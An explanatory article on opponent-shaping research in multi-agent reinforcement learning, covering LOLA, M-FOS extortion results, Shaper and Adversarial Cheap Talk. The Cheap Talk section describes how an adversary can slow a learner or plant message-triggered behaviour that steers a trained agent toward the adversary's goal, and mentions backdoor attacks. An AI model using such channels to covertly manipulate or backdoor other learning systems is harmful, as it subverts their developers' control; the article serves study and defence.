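# Chris Lu's opponent shaping and multi-agent learning research after M-FOS

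## What it means to shape another agent's learning

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning where several agents improve by trial and error in a shared environment. A shaping agent chooses its actions both for their immediate reward and for their effect on how another agent learns. This other agent, called the opponent or co-player, can be a partner or a rival. Most of the research concerns general-sum games, where one player's gain need not be another's loss. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the first such method for reinforcement learning. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, which learns how to shape by trial and error instead of using LOLA's calculus.

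Chris Lu, the first author of the M-FOS paper, began his doctorate at Oxford in October 2021 under Jakob Foerster, who had led the work on LOLA. Lu also led "Adversarial Cheap Talk", in which one agent can influence a learner only by writing messages into the learner's observations. On the other papers he is a co-author: second of four on POLA, a revision of LOLA; fifth of eight on the paper by Khan, Willi and colleagues about Shaper, a successor to M-FOS for larger games; fifth of seven on a paper about games with more than two players; and third of six on Fung, Zhang and colleagues' *Analyzing the Sample Complexity of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2023), which works out how much experience M-FOS needs. He has since moved to other subjects. His home page lists the shaping papers without comment and says that he joined OpenAI in October 2024 and works there as a researcher on automated AI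 research.

### Why naive learners defect

The standard test case is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose, round after round, whether to cooperate or defect, and each can see what happened in the round before. In the version told in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, the scores are years in prison:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
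|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | −1 each | you −3, other 0 |
| **You defect** | you 0, other −3 | −2 each |

A naive learner improves its own reward while treating the other player as a fixed part of the environment. Its policy, or rule for choosing actions, consists here of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. After each episode (one play of the whole repeated game), it computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to those probabilities would raise its return fastest, and adjusts them in that direction.

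Under these payoffs, cooperating lowers your score by one point and raises your co-player's by two, whatever your co-player does. Suppose your co-player looks only at your last move, and cooperates with probability *p* if you cooperated and *q* if you defected. Cooperating then loses you 1 point now and gains you an expected 2(*p* − *q*) points in the next round, slightly discounted for the delay. The gain exceeds the loss only if *p* is greater than *q* by more than about a half (0.52, at the discount rate Foerster and colleagues used).

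Random starting policies rarely have a gap that wide, so each learner's gradient usually points towards defection. As both learners follow their gradients, the gap shrinks further. Once the co-player always defects, *p* and *q* are both zero and cooperating alone gains nothing. Over 50 training runs, Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, almost exactly the score for permanent mutual defection.

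If one of the players instead uses tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation and then copies the other's last move, the gap is 1. The same naive learner, with the same selfish update, now moves towards cooperation because cooperating has become more profitable. A player who cooperates no matter what, by contrast, has a gap of zero and teaches the learner to defect.

### LOLA and its limits

LOLA builds this influence into the update itself. Write θ¹ and θ² for the parameters of the two policies and V¹ and V² for the returns the players can expect. A naive learner climbs the gradient of V¹(θ¹, θ²). A LOLA agent climbs the gradient of its return as it will be after the co-player's next learning step:

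$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1\big(\theta^1,\ \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2\big), \qquad \Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

Here δ and η are step sizes. The co-player's update, Δθ², depends on θ¹, so differentiating through it adds a term to the ordinary gradient. This term multiplies how much agent 1 would gain from a shift in the co-player's policy by how much agent 1 can influence that shift. In the dilemma, the term favours widening the gap between *p* and *q*. Two LOLA agents with exact gradients, each maximising only its own score, averaged −1.06 per round and played tit-for-tat about 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive pairs.

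To use the formula, though, agent 1 needs the co-player's parameters and a learning rule it can differentiate. Foerster and colleagues tried estimating the parameters from behaviour instead, in the Coin Game, a small grid world where a player earns one point for picking up any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes the other player lose two. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they could read each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to estimate them.

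The extra term also contains second-order derivatives, which an agent must usually estimate from sampled play. These estimates are noisy, which makes training unstable. (A later method, Advantage Alignment, achieves shaping with a first-order update, as the essay *opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation* explains.) LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead, so it cannot plan to give up reward now to influence how the co-player will behave fifty updates later.

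In slides for a 2022 conference talk on M-FOS, Lu, Willi and colleagues add that LOLA is "inconsistent" because it assumes a naive co-player even when it faces another LOLA agent. This can lead to large losses. In the Chicken Game, where two drivers who both go straight lose 100 points each, Lu and colleagues recorded an average of −85.96 for a pair of LOLA agents. Each agent apparently went straight because it predicted that the other would learn to swerve.

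### The M-FOS meta-game

M-FOS treats the co-player's learning as part of the environment and has no formula for it. Its agent plays a meta-game in which each step is a whole episode of the original game.

1. Both players start with random policies. The pair of policies last played is the *meta-state*, and the M-FOS agent reads it.
2. The agent outputs a complete new policy for itself. This is the *meta-action*.
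3. Meanwhile the co-player updates its own policy by whatever learning rule it has.
4. The two play an episode with their new policies. The M-FOS agent's return from it is the *meta-reward*, and the new pair of policies is the next meta-state.

A hundred of these steps make up a trial. The quantity that training pushes up is the sum over the trial,

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R^i\big(\phi^i_t, \phi^{-i}_t\big)\right],$$

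where φⁱ and φ⁻ⁱ are the policies of the M-FOS agent and the co-player in episode *t*, Rⁱ is the M-FOS agent's return, and θ stands for the parameters of the network that chooses φⁱ. A poor result in episode 3 is acceptable if it leaves the co-player easier to deal with in the 97 that follow. When the trial ends, the optimiser adjusts θ and the next trial begins against a fresh co-player.

"Model-free" means that the agent needs no model of how the co-player learns. M-FOS can still use the co-player's policy, and in the matrix games it receives all five of that policy's probabilities after every episode. It has to rely on the record of past play only in the Coin Game, where the policies are neural networks too large to use as input.

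The outer loop can use any optimiser that needs only scores. In the matrix games, Lu and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm) and a genetic algorithm, which mutates a population of candidates and breeds from the best. Much of the later work uses a relative of the genetic algorithm called evolution strategies (ES). ES makes many copies of the current parameters, adds a small random change to each, runs every copy through a full trial, and then moves the parameters towards the changes that scored well, in proportion to their scores. Because ES needs only one score per trial, the trial can be any length and the learning inside it doesn't have to be differentiable, but ES needs a great many trials.

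### Extortion and cooperation

These are the average scores per round that Lu and colleagues report for the prisoner's dilemma:

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Naive v. naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA v. naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS v. naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS v. LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS v. M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner averages −2.14. It would have done better to defect every time instead of learning, since a player who does that can never average below −2. Plots of the trials show M-FOS playing tit-for-tat until the learner becomes cooperative, then switching back and forth between a policy that still rewards cooperation somewhat and one that only defects. Because the learner changes by small gradient steps, it is always adapting to a policy M-FOS has already dropped.

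That is exploitation of a slow learner, which differs slightly from the "extortion" the paper is known for. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that the game has fixed strategies that force a linear relation between the two players' scores, favouring the extortioner, while cooperation remains the other player's best reply. For example, an extortioner might cooperate with probability 0.6 after you cooperate and never after you defect. You average −1.8 if you always cooperate and −2 if you always defect, so you cooperate, and the extortioner averages −0.6.

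To test whether M-FOS would discover extortion, Lu and colleagues trained it against a co-player that it could not beat just by adapting faster. The co-player saw M-FOS's next policy in advance and took a thousand gradient steps to find its best reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, and the possible scores against its policy lay close to a straight line tilted in its favour. Lu and colleagues believe M-FOS is the first learning algorithm to discover extortion, and this experiment is better evidence of extortion than the one with naive learners.

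The choice of optimiser affected the results more than the headline table shows, because the table reports only the better of the two for each pairing. Against LOLA, only the genetic algorithm found the exploiting strategy. With PPO, the match ended at −1.03 to −1.02, which is ordinary cooperation. PPO did better against naive learners. The table therefore shows what a shaper can achieve in these games, but a given training run may well fall short of that.

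The cooperative result of −1.01 when two M-FOS agents train together also depends on the training schedule. Two agents learning independently in a general-sum game can reach almost any outcome, depending on where they start. Lu and colleagues therefore first trained each M-FOS agent against only naive learners, then slowly raised the chance of meeting another M-FOS agent until it faced only M-FOS agents. Under that schedule, the agents mostly learned tit-for-tat. Since neither agent differentiates through the other's learning, they also avoid the regress in which each must model the other modelling it.

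Results were similar in the Coin Game, where the policies were neural networks. Two naive PPO learners scored 4.25 each. When a PPO learner played against M-FOS, it scored −24.62 and M-FOS scored 44.26. Two M-FOS agents scored 20.56 each. In both the Coin Game and the prisoner's dilemma, a shaper and a naive learner scored more in total than two naive learners did (19.64 against 8.5 in the Coin Game), but the naive learner scored less than it would have against another naive learner.

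### Best responses and changed rewards

An agent can respond perfectly to its co-player without shaping it. Against someone who currently always cooperates, the best response is to defect and collect 0 per round, but this works only until the co-player learns. Predicting the co-player's next update and preparing the best reply is not shaping either. Earlier work had done that, and Foerster and colleagues say LOLA differs because it differentiates through the update and so accounts for how it can change that update.

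Matching pennies shows the difference in a zero-sum game. Each player chooses heads or tails, and one wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. At equilibrium both play at random and average zero. Against a naive learner, LOLA drifted towards that equilibrium and gained 0.02 per round. M-FOS gained 0.20 by repeatedly drawing the learner into predictable habits and anticipating its moves.

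Shaping also leaves the rewards of the game unchanged. An M-FOS agent that punishes defection uses moves the game already allows, and often lowers its own score by doing so, whereas a regulator who fined defectors would change the payoff table. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes one experiment that comes closer to changing the rewards. When M-FOS had the average reward of both players as its goal, it led every co-player tested to full mutual cooperation. Only the shaper's objective had changed, and the co-players still pursued their own scores under the original payoffs.

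In all of these games, the shaper influences the learner through moves that also affect the score. Lu and colleagues end their 2022 slides by asking whether M-FOS could influence a learner over a "cheap talk channel", which carries messages but has no effect on the environment.

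## Influencing a learner only through what it observes

*Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) found that an agent that can only write extra numbers into a learner's observations can still slow its learning, speed it up, or prepare it to pursue a different goal later, at least for neural-network learners in small simulated tasks. An early version went to a 2022 workshop on machine learning for cybersecurity, and the paper's terms fit that setting, with the learner called the Victim and the agent writing the messages called the Adversary.

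In a TalkRL podcast interview (*Jakob Foerster*, 2023), Foerster explained why the group chose such a restricted form of influence. It was already clear that one agent can shape another by acting in a shared environment, but paying people and changing the world around them both cost money. Foerster wanted to know whether an agent could still shape a learner by setting bits "that nobody cares about or should care about."

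### The Cheap Talk MDP

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of a single learner's task. In state *s* the learner takes an action *a*, receives a reward R(*s*, *a*), and moves to a new state *s′* with probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*). A Cheap Talk MDP adds a message *m* = *f*(*s*), where the Adversary chooses the function *f*. The Victim observes the pair (*s*, *m*) in place of *s* alone:

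$$a \sim \pi_\theta\big(\cdot \mid s, f(s)\big), \qquad r = R(s,a), \qquad s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)$$

Here π is the Victim's policy and θ its parameters. The message enters the first expression and neither of the others, which leaves the Adversary with very little to work with. It cannot:

- hide anything, because the Victim still sees the whole of *s*;
- alter the rewards or the way the environment changes;
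- make the task shift over time, because *f* stays the same throughout the Victim's training;
- add randomness, because *f* is deterministic;
- react to the Victim, because *f* takes only the state as input and never receives the Victim's actions or parameters.

Other attacks on reinforcement learning usually give the attacker more control. An attacker who perturbs observations changes *s* itself, for instance by altering pixels in a camera image, so that the Victim mistakes one situation for another. An attacker who poisons rewards can directly teach the Victim the wrong goal.

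The term "cheap talk" comes from economics, where it has a somewhat different meaning. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a Sender with private information and a Receiver whose action determines how well both do. In equilibrium the Sender reveals only which of several ranges the information falls in, and the Receiver pays attention because even this vague report is useful. In a Cheap Talk MDP, the Adversary knows nothing that the Victim doesn't. Anyone who can see *s* could work out the message *f*(*s*), so an ideal learner would have no reason to read it.

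### Why a lookup table is immune

Lu and colleagues prove two propositions about learners that are safe from this kind of influence. Proposition 1 concerns tabular learners, which store a separate entry for each possible observation.

For example, a task might have two states, A and B, and two actions, Left and Right. Right earns 1 point in A, Left earns 1 point in B, the other choices earn nothing, and each episode ends after one action. The message is either 0 or 1, so the Victim's table has four rows. Every entry starts at zero, and after each action the Victim moves the matching entry halfway towards the reward it received.

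Suppose the Victim tries Right twice in A and Left once in B. Its estimate for Right in A goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, and its estimate for Left in B goes to 0.5. Here is the resulting table under two different Adversaries, with each cell giving the estimates for Left and Right:

| Row (state, message) | Adversary sends 0 in A and 0 in B | Adversary sends 1 in A and 0 in B |
|---|---|---|
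| A, 0 | 0, 0.75 | never used |
| A, 1 | never used | 0, 0.75 |
| B, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| B, 1 | never used | never used |

The numbers for A have moved to another row and are otherwise the same. Because *f* is deterministic and never changes, the Victim uses exactly one row per state, and it fills in that row as it would have under any other label. In longer episodes, an update also uses the value of the next state, but that state's row has the same contents under either Adversary. Given the same random draws, the Victim therefore learns the same policy whatever the messages are. The argument requires all the rows for a given state to start out equal, because otherwise the Adversary could pick a better or worse starting point.

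### How messages reach a neural network

A neural network computes its estimates for every observation from one set of weights, rather than storing them in separate rows, so an update made in one state also changes its estimates in others. This is how a network generalises to situations it has not met, and it is the only remaining way for the Adversary to influence the learner. On TalkRL, Foerster likewise attributed the whole effect to function approximation, the use of such a network in place of a table.

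This can happen in a model with only three weights. Let the estimated value of Right be *w*_A + *w*_m·*m* in state A and *w*_B + *w*_m·*m* in state B. Suppose this time that Right is worth 1 point in both states, all three weights start at zero, and the message *m* is 1 in A. The learner tries Right in A, finds its estimate too low by 1, and takes a gradient step of size ¼. Both *w*_A and *w*_m rise to 0.25, so the estimate for A becomes 0.5.

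The learner hasn't visited B yet, but its estimate for B may have changed as well, depending on the message there:

| Message in B | New estimate for B | Effect on learning about B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | a head start |
| 0 | 0 | none |
| −1 | −0.25 | a setback |

In general, a small gradient step of size α in state A changes the estimate *Q* in state B by approximately

$$\Delta Q(B) \approx \alpha\,\delta_A\ \nabla_w Q(A)\cdot\nabla_w Q(B),$$

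where δ_A is the error in A. In the example, the product of the two gradients is simply the message in A times the message in B. When the result pushes the estimate for B the wrong way, the two states interfere with each other. An Adversary can thus do damage without any message being false. It only has to make states look alike to the network when they call for different behaviour, or look different when they call for the same.

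### Slower learning

With enough training, the three-weight learner still gets both states right, because *w*_A and *w*_B can compensate for any change in *w*_m. Proposition 2 gives a more general result. If a learner is guaranteed to reach an optimal policy in any ordinary MDP, it will also reach one in a Cheap Talk MDP, with the same return it would have had without the messages. This is because, for a fixed *f*, the pairs (*s*, *f*(*s*)) are the original states relabeled, so the Cheap Talk MDP is itself an ordinary MDP and the guarantee still applies.

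A guarantee like that covers where learning ends up, not how long it takes. A Victim that takes a million extra episodes to reach the optimum still satisfies it. PPO with a neural network, which Lu and colleagues test, has no general guarantee of reaching the optimum, so it can also get stuck on a poor policy.

### Training the Adversary

The Adversary is a neural network with parameters φ. To score one setting of φ, Lu and colleagues start a Victim with random weights and let it learn by PPO for its entire training run, with the same message function in place from beginning to end. The score is the Victim's average return over all N episodes of the run:

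$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_n\right]$$

A harmful Adversary minimises J, while a helpful one, called an Ally, maximises it. Evolution strategies then improve φ, testing each variation on fresh Victims. Because J averages over the whole run, a delay counts as harm even if the Victim recovers by the end. The objective therefore rewards the Adversary for the kind of damage that Proposition 2 allows.

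The Adversary must choose one function before the Victim takes its first step, whereas an M-FOS agent can change its policy after every episode. The Adversary can therefore influence the Victim only by anticipating how a typical Victim will learn.

Lu and colleagues compare their method, ACT, with robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), an older approach that trains an adversary alongside the learner. The RARL adversary looks for whatever lowers the learner's reward at its current stage of training, so it has no incentive to leave the learner alone now in order to do more damage later. ACT, in contrast, evaluates a message function by its effect on the whole training run. Because the RARL adversary keeps learning, its policy also changes during the learner's training, which the definition of a Cheap Talk MDP forbids.

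### Harm and help

The experiments use PPO Victims, with ten random seeds, in four standard simulated tasks. In Cartpole, the Victim moves a cart to keep a pole upright. In Pendulum, it balances a swinging rod vertically, and in Reacher, it moves a jointed arm to a target. The fourth task is Breakout from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games.

The Adversary lowered the Victims' performance during training, and videos on the *Adversarial Cheap Talk* project page (2023) show how they behaved. With a harmful Adversary, the Cartpole Victim learned to balance the pole but often ran into the edge of the track before reaching the maximum of 200 steps. The Pendulum Victim kept spinning the rod, and the Reacher Victim spun its arm instead of heading for the target. Each Victim seems to have got stuck on a strategy that was better than similar ones but far from the best.

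Lu and colleagues attribute the damage to interference between the gradients for different states, the mechanism in the three-weight example. The two propositions strongly support that explanation. The messages conceal nothing and change no reward, so a Victim that does worse because of them must have a weakness in its network or its learning algorithm. The videos are weaker evidence because, although the messages and the Victim's actions appear to move together, the messages depend on the state and any competent policy's actions do too, so they would be somewhat correlated even if the Victim ignored the channel.

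With an Ally, the Victims kept the pole up for all 200 steps, balanced the rod, and moved the arm to its target. Foerster said on TalkRL that the messages can "vastly accelerate" learning. They contain no new information, but a network has to learn which combinations of its inputs matter, and an Ally can do some of that work in advance by sending a ready-made feature. In Pendulum, for example, it could in principle send a number whose sign shows which way the rod needs a push.

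The Ally also makes the harmful result more convincing. The same channel helped or hurt learning depending on what Lu and colleagues trained its messages to do, which makes it less likely that the Victims were just struggling with a few extra inputs.

### Steering a trained Victim

In the last set of experiments, the Adversary must get the Victim to pursue the Adversary's own goal after the Victim's training has ended. Lu and colleagues jointly optimise two message functions, one used during training and the other afterwards.

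With the training messages in place, the Victims generally performed their normal task well. When the second set of messages replaced the first, the Victims' behaviour changed at once, without further learning. The Cartpole Victim moved to a position on the track that the Adversary had chosen. The Pendulum Victim held the rod near a different angle. The Reacher Victim, which had learned to reach for a blue circle, reached for a yellow one. The second message function had only one attempt at each Victim and no access to its weights, so it could not have been tuned to that Victim's weaknesses by trial and error.

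This result is more alarming than slower learning, but it requires a more powerful Adversary, one that can change its message function after training. Both propositions assume that the function stays fixed. Without that assumption, even a lookup table is not entirely safe. In the two-state example, an Adversary that sent 0 throughout training could switch to 1 in state A, moving the Victim to a row it has never used, where it would choose at random. The Victim would perform badly, but it would not have acquired a new goal. To acquire one, it must have learned something during training about how to respond to messages it has not yet seen, which requires a network that generalises.

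### How little access the Adversary needs

The abstract of *Adversarial Cheap Talk* contrasts its setting with attacks that assume "highly-privileged access" to the Victim. This is a fair description of what happens once a Victim starts to learn, but it leaves out what the Adversary needs beforehand.

In Cartpole, Lu and colleagues trained 8,388,608 Victims from scratch in about two hours on four GPUs, with 8,192 Victims in each of 1,024 rounds of evolution strategies. (An appendix gives the number of rounds as 2,049, which would roughly double the total.) The Adversary has no access to the weights of the Victim it is tested against, but its own weights reflect the results of millions of Victims that learned the same task with the same algorithm. To repeat this against a real system, an attacker would need a fast simulator of the Victim's environment, a good idea of how the Victim learns,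 and access to the true state at every step, since the message is a function of that state.

The error bars also reflect only the variation between Victims trained with different random seeds against a single Adversary. They show that this Adversary's effect does not depend on a lucky choice of Victim, but not how often a new run of evolution strategies would produce an Adversary that good. This matters because, in the M-FOS results, one optimiser found a strategy that exploited LOLA and another did not.

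Research on backdoors, meaning hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off after training, has mostly assumed more access to the Victim. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) assume that the attacker has broken into the training system and can alter both observations and rewards. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) consider a weaker attacker, who cannot change the rewards or any sensor other than the camera but can still tamper with a small share of the images in the training data.

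### Realism and defences

In a TalkRL interview about the work, Foerster gave the stock market as a possible real-world case. A trader can place orders far from the current price at little cost, and other traders' learning systems may take in those orders as part of the order book. Foerster suggested that, in the extreme case, someone could use such orders to train a competitor's system to make money for someone other than the competitor. He also gave the example of Reddit posts, since developers tend to train on whatever data they can find.

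Both examples make it plausible that such channels exist, but it is less clear that an attacker could exploit them as Lu and colleagues did. Nobody can rerun a financial market eight million times with a rival's private learning algorithm inside it. An attacker who used a rough simulation instead would need the effect to carry over to a learner and a market that both differ from the simulated ones. Distant orders are also not purely cheap talk, because other traders may react to them and move the price.

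Foerster left the question of defence open in the interview, but the propositions suggest some places to start. A lookup table would resist the train-time attack, but tasks of any practical size have far too many states for one. A developer who knows which inputs are irrelevant to the task can delete them, or scramble them during training so that the network learns to ignore them. Identifying those inputs is difficult. A search for inputs that add no information beyond the rest would find an Adversary's messages, but also an Ally's, along with many of the redundant features that engineers include on purpose because they make learning easier.

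A developer can also test the finished policy by keeping the true state fixed, changing one input at a time, and checking whether the action changes when it shouldn't. The steered Victims would probably fail this test if the developer happened to try the right messages. They would pass an ordinary evaluation, because they balance the pole and reach for the blue circle when they receive the messages used in training.

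## Extending shaping to longer and more complex games

LOLA and M-FOS gave their clearest results in games where a policy is only five numbers. Moving to neural networks exposed a weakness in LOLA, which measures its steps by changes in parameters instead of behaviour. If one program represents the log-odds of cooperating as θ and another represents them as 2θ, a gradient step with the same learning rate moves the second policy's log-odds four times as far. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, showed that two networks with identical behaviour but different weights can have quite different policies after a single LOLA update. Their method, POLA, looks for the policy that maximizes its return after the co-player's next update, minus a penalty for changing its own action probabilities. With networks that remember the whole game, POLA agents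 almost always cooperated with each other and still defected against a player who always defects, while pairs of LOLA agents often ended up defecting permanently. The exact POLA update is usually intractable, and the practical approximation needs many simulated games per update.

### History and context

POLA still works by differentiating through the co-player's learning. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, started from M-FOS instead and examined what a shaping agent has to remember. They distinguish two kinds of memory:

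- **History** is the record of the current episode. An agent needs it for tit-for-tat, or for any other strategy that responds to what the co-player just did.
- **Context** is the record of earlier episodes in the same trial. If the co-player cooperated in a third of the rounds in episode 10 and in half of them in episode 20, an agent with context can tell that the co-player is becoming more cooperative.

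In games that need neural networks, M-FOS uses two. The inner network plays the game, and its memory resets at the end of each episode, so it has history (memory within an episode) but no context (memory across episodes). The second network keeps information from earlier episodes and gives the inner one a list of numbers at the start of each episode, which stays fixed until the episode ends.

Shaper, the method Khan and colleagues propose, needs only one recurrent network, which has an internal memory that it updates at every step. The network picks each action based on its latest observation and this memory. The memory carries over between episodes and resets only at the end of the trial, when evolution strategies (ES) adjust the network's weights.

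Shaper's weights stay fixed during a trial, so it has to keep whatever it learns about a particular co-player in its memory. M-FOS can in principle represent the same strategies, but Khan and colleagues suggest that its extra complexity makes them harder for ES to find.

A co-player usually learns from a batch of games played in parallel, but each copy of Shaper's memory follows only one of them. Khan and colleagues therefore tried mixing each memory with the average over the batch. This helped M-FOS learn faster in the prisoner's dilemma but made no significant difference to Shaper.

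### The prisoner's dilemma on a grid

Cooperating is a single move in a matrix game, but in "IPD in the Matrix" it takes many steps. Two agents walk around a grid, each seeing only part of it, and collect Cooperate coins and Defect coins. An agent can then fire a beam at the other, and if the beam hits an agent holding at least one coin, the two play a round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent's mix of coins sets its probability of cooperating, so an agent with one Cooperate coin and three Defect coins cooperates with probability 25%. Both agents then freeze for five steps, see what the other had collected, and start again in new places with the coins restored.

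The table gives average rewards against naive learners and includes results from two simpler games. The Good Shepherd, a method from about the same time as M-FOS, has no memory beyond what the game displays.

| Game | First agent v. naive learner | First agent | Co-player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPD in the Matrix, per episode | Shaper | 22.44 | 21.49 | 43.93 |
| | Good Shepherd | 16.16 | 24.35 | 40.51 |
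| | M-FOS with ES | 15.49 | 23.88 | 39.37 |
| | M-FOS with PPO | 7.42 | 7.28 | 14.70 |
| | Naive learner | 5.56 | 5.56 | 11.12 |
| Finite prisoner's dilemma, per step | Shaper | −0.1 | −2.8 | −2.9 |
| | Naive learner | −2.0 | −2.0 | −4.0 |
| Coin Game, per episode | Shaper | 4.63 | −3.35 | 1.28 |
| | M-FOS with ES | 3.13 | 2.27 | 5.40 |
| | Naive learner | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

In IPD in the Matrix, Shaper and its co-player each score about four times as much as two naive learners playing each other. Most of that improvement comes from the optimiser. Switching M-FOS from PPO to ES raises the total score by almost 25 points, and replacing M-FOS with Shaper adds fewer than 5. Shaper also takes a larger share of the total than M-FOS and the Good Shepherd do, since its co-player scores slightly less than theirs.

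Shaper gets this result by picking up almost every coin on the grid during the first 20 episodes, especially the Defect coins, which leaves mostly Cooperate coins for the co-player. The co-player is then rewarded for playing a fairly cooperative round and learns to collect Cooperate coins. By the end of the trial, about 60% of the co-player's coins and 40% of Shaper's are Cooperate coins, compared with about 10% for naive pairs. Some of that 60% may reflect which coins Shaper leaves behind, because it still collects about three per round. Testing the co-player alone on the grid would show how much of the preference it had learned.

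In the finite prisoner's dilemma, as in the earlier M-FOS experiments, the players' combined reward rises while the co-player's falls. The combined reward goes from −4.0 to −2.9 because the players serve three years in prison between them when only one defects and four when both do. The co-player's reward falls by 0.8 per step.

The Coin Game total also rises while the co-player loses, but this gain disappeared when Khan and colleagues continued the trials for 5,000 episodes, until the rewards had settled. Shaper and its co-player then totalled 0.37, compared with 0.75 for two naive learners. M-FOS with ES left both players better off than naive learners in this game, although M-FOS had heavily exploited its co-player in Lu and colleagues' Coin Game experiment. The two groups used different versions of the algorithm and the game, so a method's name alone does not reliably indicate whether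 its co-player will gain or lose.

### Blocking a learner and facing one that has stopped

By the end of its training, a shaper has played the Coin Game many thousands of times, while each new co-player starts untrained. Khan and colleagues found that the shaper could reach every coin first, so the co-player received almost no reward signal and learned very little. A loose definition of shaping would include this because it affects the co-player's learning, but the shaper isn't steering the co-player towards anything, and any sufficiently skilled agent could have the same effect by accident.

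To rule this out, they checked whether a new learner could learn to collect coins against a trained naive agent. It struggled in the original Coin Game, but succeeded after they changed its view of the grid so that it always saw itself at the centre. They also used trained naive agents as a control in IPD in the Matrix, where a trained agent and a new learner scored only 6.33 and 6.96. Experience at the game therefore explains little of Shaper's 22.44.

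The opposite case is a co-player that stops learning. In one prisoner's dilemma experiment, the co-player froze its policy after two episodes, which Shaper had never encountered in training. Giving up reward to encourage cooperation no longer helped, because there was no learning left to influence, and the best response was to defect whatever the frozen policy was. Shaper switched to defection and averaged −0.8 to the co-player's −2.0. An agent without context kept trying to shape and averaged −1.25 to −1.75. The test distinguishes an agent that tracks its co-player's learning from one that follows a routine that happens to work on typical learners.

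It is less clear which agent Shaper was compared with. Khan and colleagues label it "Shaper w/o Context" in their results table, but in the experiment's description and plots they identify it as the Good Shepherd, which has no recurrent memory. If it was the Good Shepherd, the gap between the two agents doesn't isolate the value of context.

The labels for a second experiment, on matching pennies, are also inconsistent. The table lists a "Shaper w/o History", but according to the text, Khan and colleagues wiped this agent's memory between episodes, which removes *context* and leaves history intact. The results fit the text's description. With two-step episodes, the full Shaper won 0.5 per step and the reduced version won nothing, because two steps reveal too little about the co-player's current policy. With 100-step episodes, both won 0.5.

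Khan and colleagues conclude that shaping needs both history and context, but their experiments support a narrower claim. Context helps when episodes are short or when the co-player's way of learning changes, but a long episode can make it unnecessary. No experiment removed history while keeping context.

### Why the Coin Game is a poor test of memory

The Good Shepherd averaged 5.44 in the Coin Game, slightly more than Shaper, and its co-player averaged −4.17. An agent with no memory shouldn't be able to punish a co-player for taking the wrong coin.

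In the Coin Game, the positions on the grid often reveal what just happened, so a memoryless agent can react to a defection as if it remembered it. For example, if both agents and a coin are on the same square, then, apart from a rare coincidence at the start of an episode, both agents went for the same coin and its replacement appeared underneath them. The first coin matched only one agent's colour, so the other agent must have defected. A strong result in the Coin Game is therefore weak evidence that a method can use history or context.

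Matching pennies is a better test because a policy that never changes offers no lasting advantage in a zero-sum game, since the co-player can learn to counter it or play at random. The Good Shepherd averaged 0.0 per step in the finite version, compared with 0.8 for M-FOS and 0.9 for Shaper. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern when they put matching pennies on a grid. IPD in the Matrix falls in between. The Good Shepherd did about as well there as M-FOS with ES, so a large part of the benefit in that game doesn't depend on memory either.

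### How far the experiments reach

These games are larger than earlier ones, but still small. Khan and colleagues used an 8×8 grid without walls because computing limits prevented them from using a larger one. The original game, from the Melting Pot set of multi-agent tests, has a 23×15 grid with walls, and its agents see pixels instead of a direct description of the squares. Even on the 8×8 grid, training took about five days on eight GPUs.

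All the shapers also trained against naive learners, and the researchers included the co-player's learning rate and discount factor in their search for good settings. A learner they had not tuned might be harder to shape.

Khan and colleagues tested the trained shapers against one another in IPD in the Matrix, with no further weight updates. Two Shapers earned 16.48 each, well above what two naive learners earned. When Shaper played M-FOS, they earned 7.32 and 5.08 respectively, not much more than the naive pair, and two Good Shepherds earned nothing. Learning to lead a naive learner to cooperate evidently doesn't guarantee cooperation with another trained shaper.

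### How much experience shaping needs

An agent that learns from whole trials needs many trials. In *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024) derived an upper bound on the number of meta-game steps needed when the co-player is a naive learner. They analysed R-FOS, a simplified version of M-FOS that uses tables instead of neural networks.

R-FOS learns with an older algorithm called R-max. It assumes that any action it has tried fewer than *m* times in a given state earns the maximum possible reward, so it keeps exploring until it has good estimates for everything that matters. With high probability, the number of steps at which its policy is still more than ε short of the best one is at most about

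$$\frac{|\hat S|^2\,|\hat A|}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6},$$

where |Ŝ| is the number of states in the meta-game, |Â| the number of meta-actions, and γ the discount factor. The formula omits constants and logarithmic factors.

The problem is that |Ŝ| and |Â| are large. A meta-action is a complete policy, which R-FOS represents as a table with one number for each of the |S||A| state-action pairs in the underlying game. If each number can take *k* values, there are *k*^(|S||A|) possible policies. When the meta-state consists of all *n* players' policies, the exponent is *n* times larger. A finer grid of values brings R-FOS closer to the best policy in the original, continuous meta-game, but it also raises *k*.

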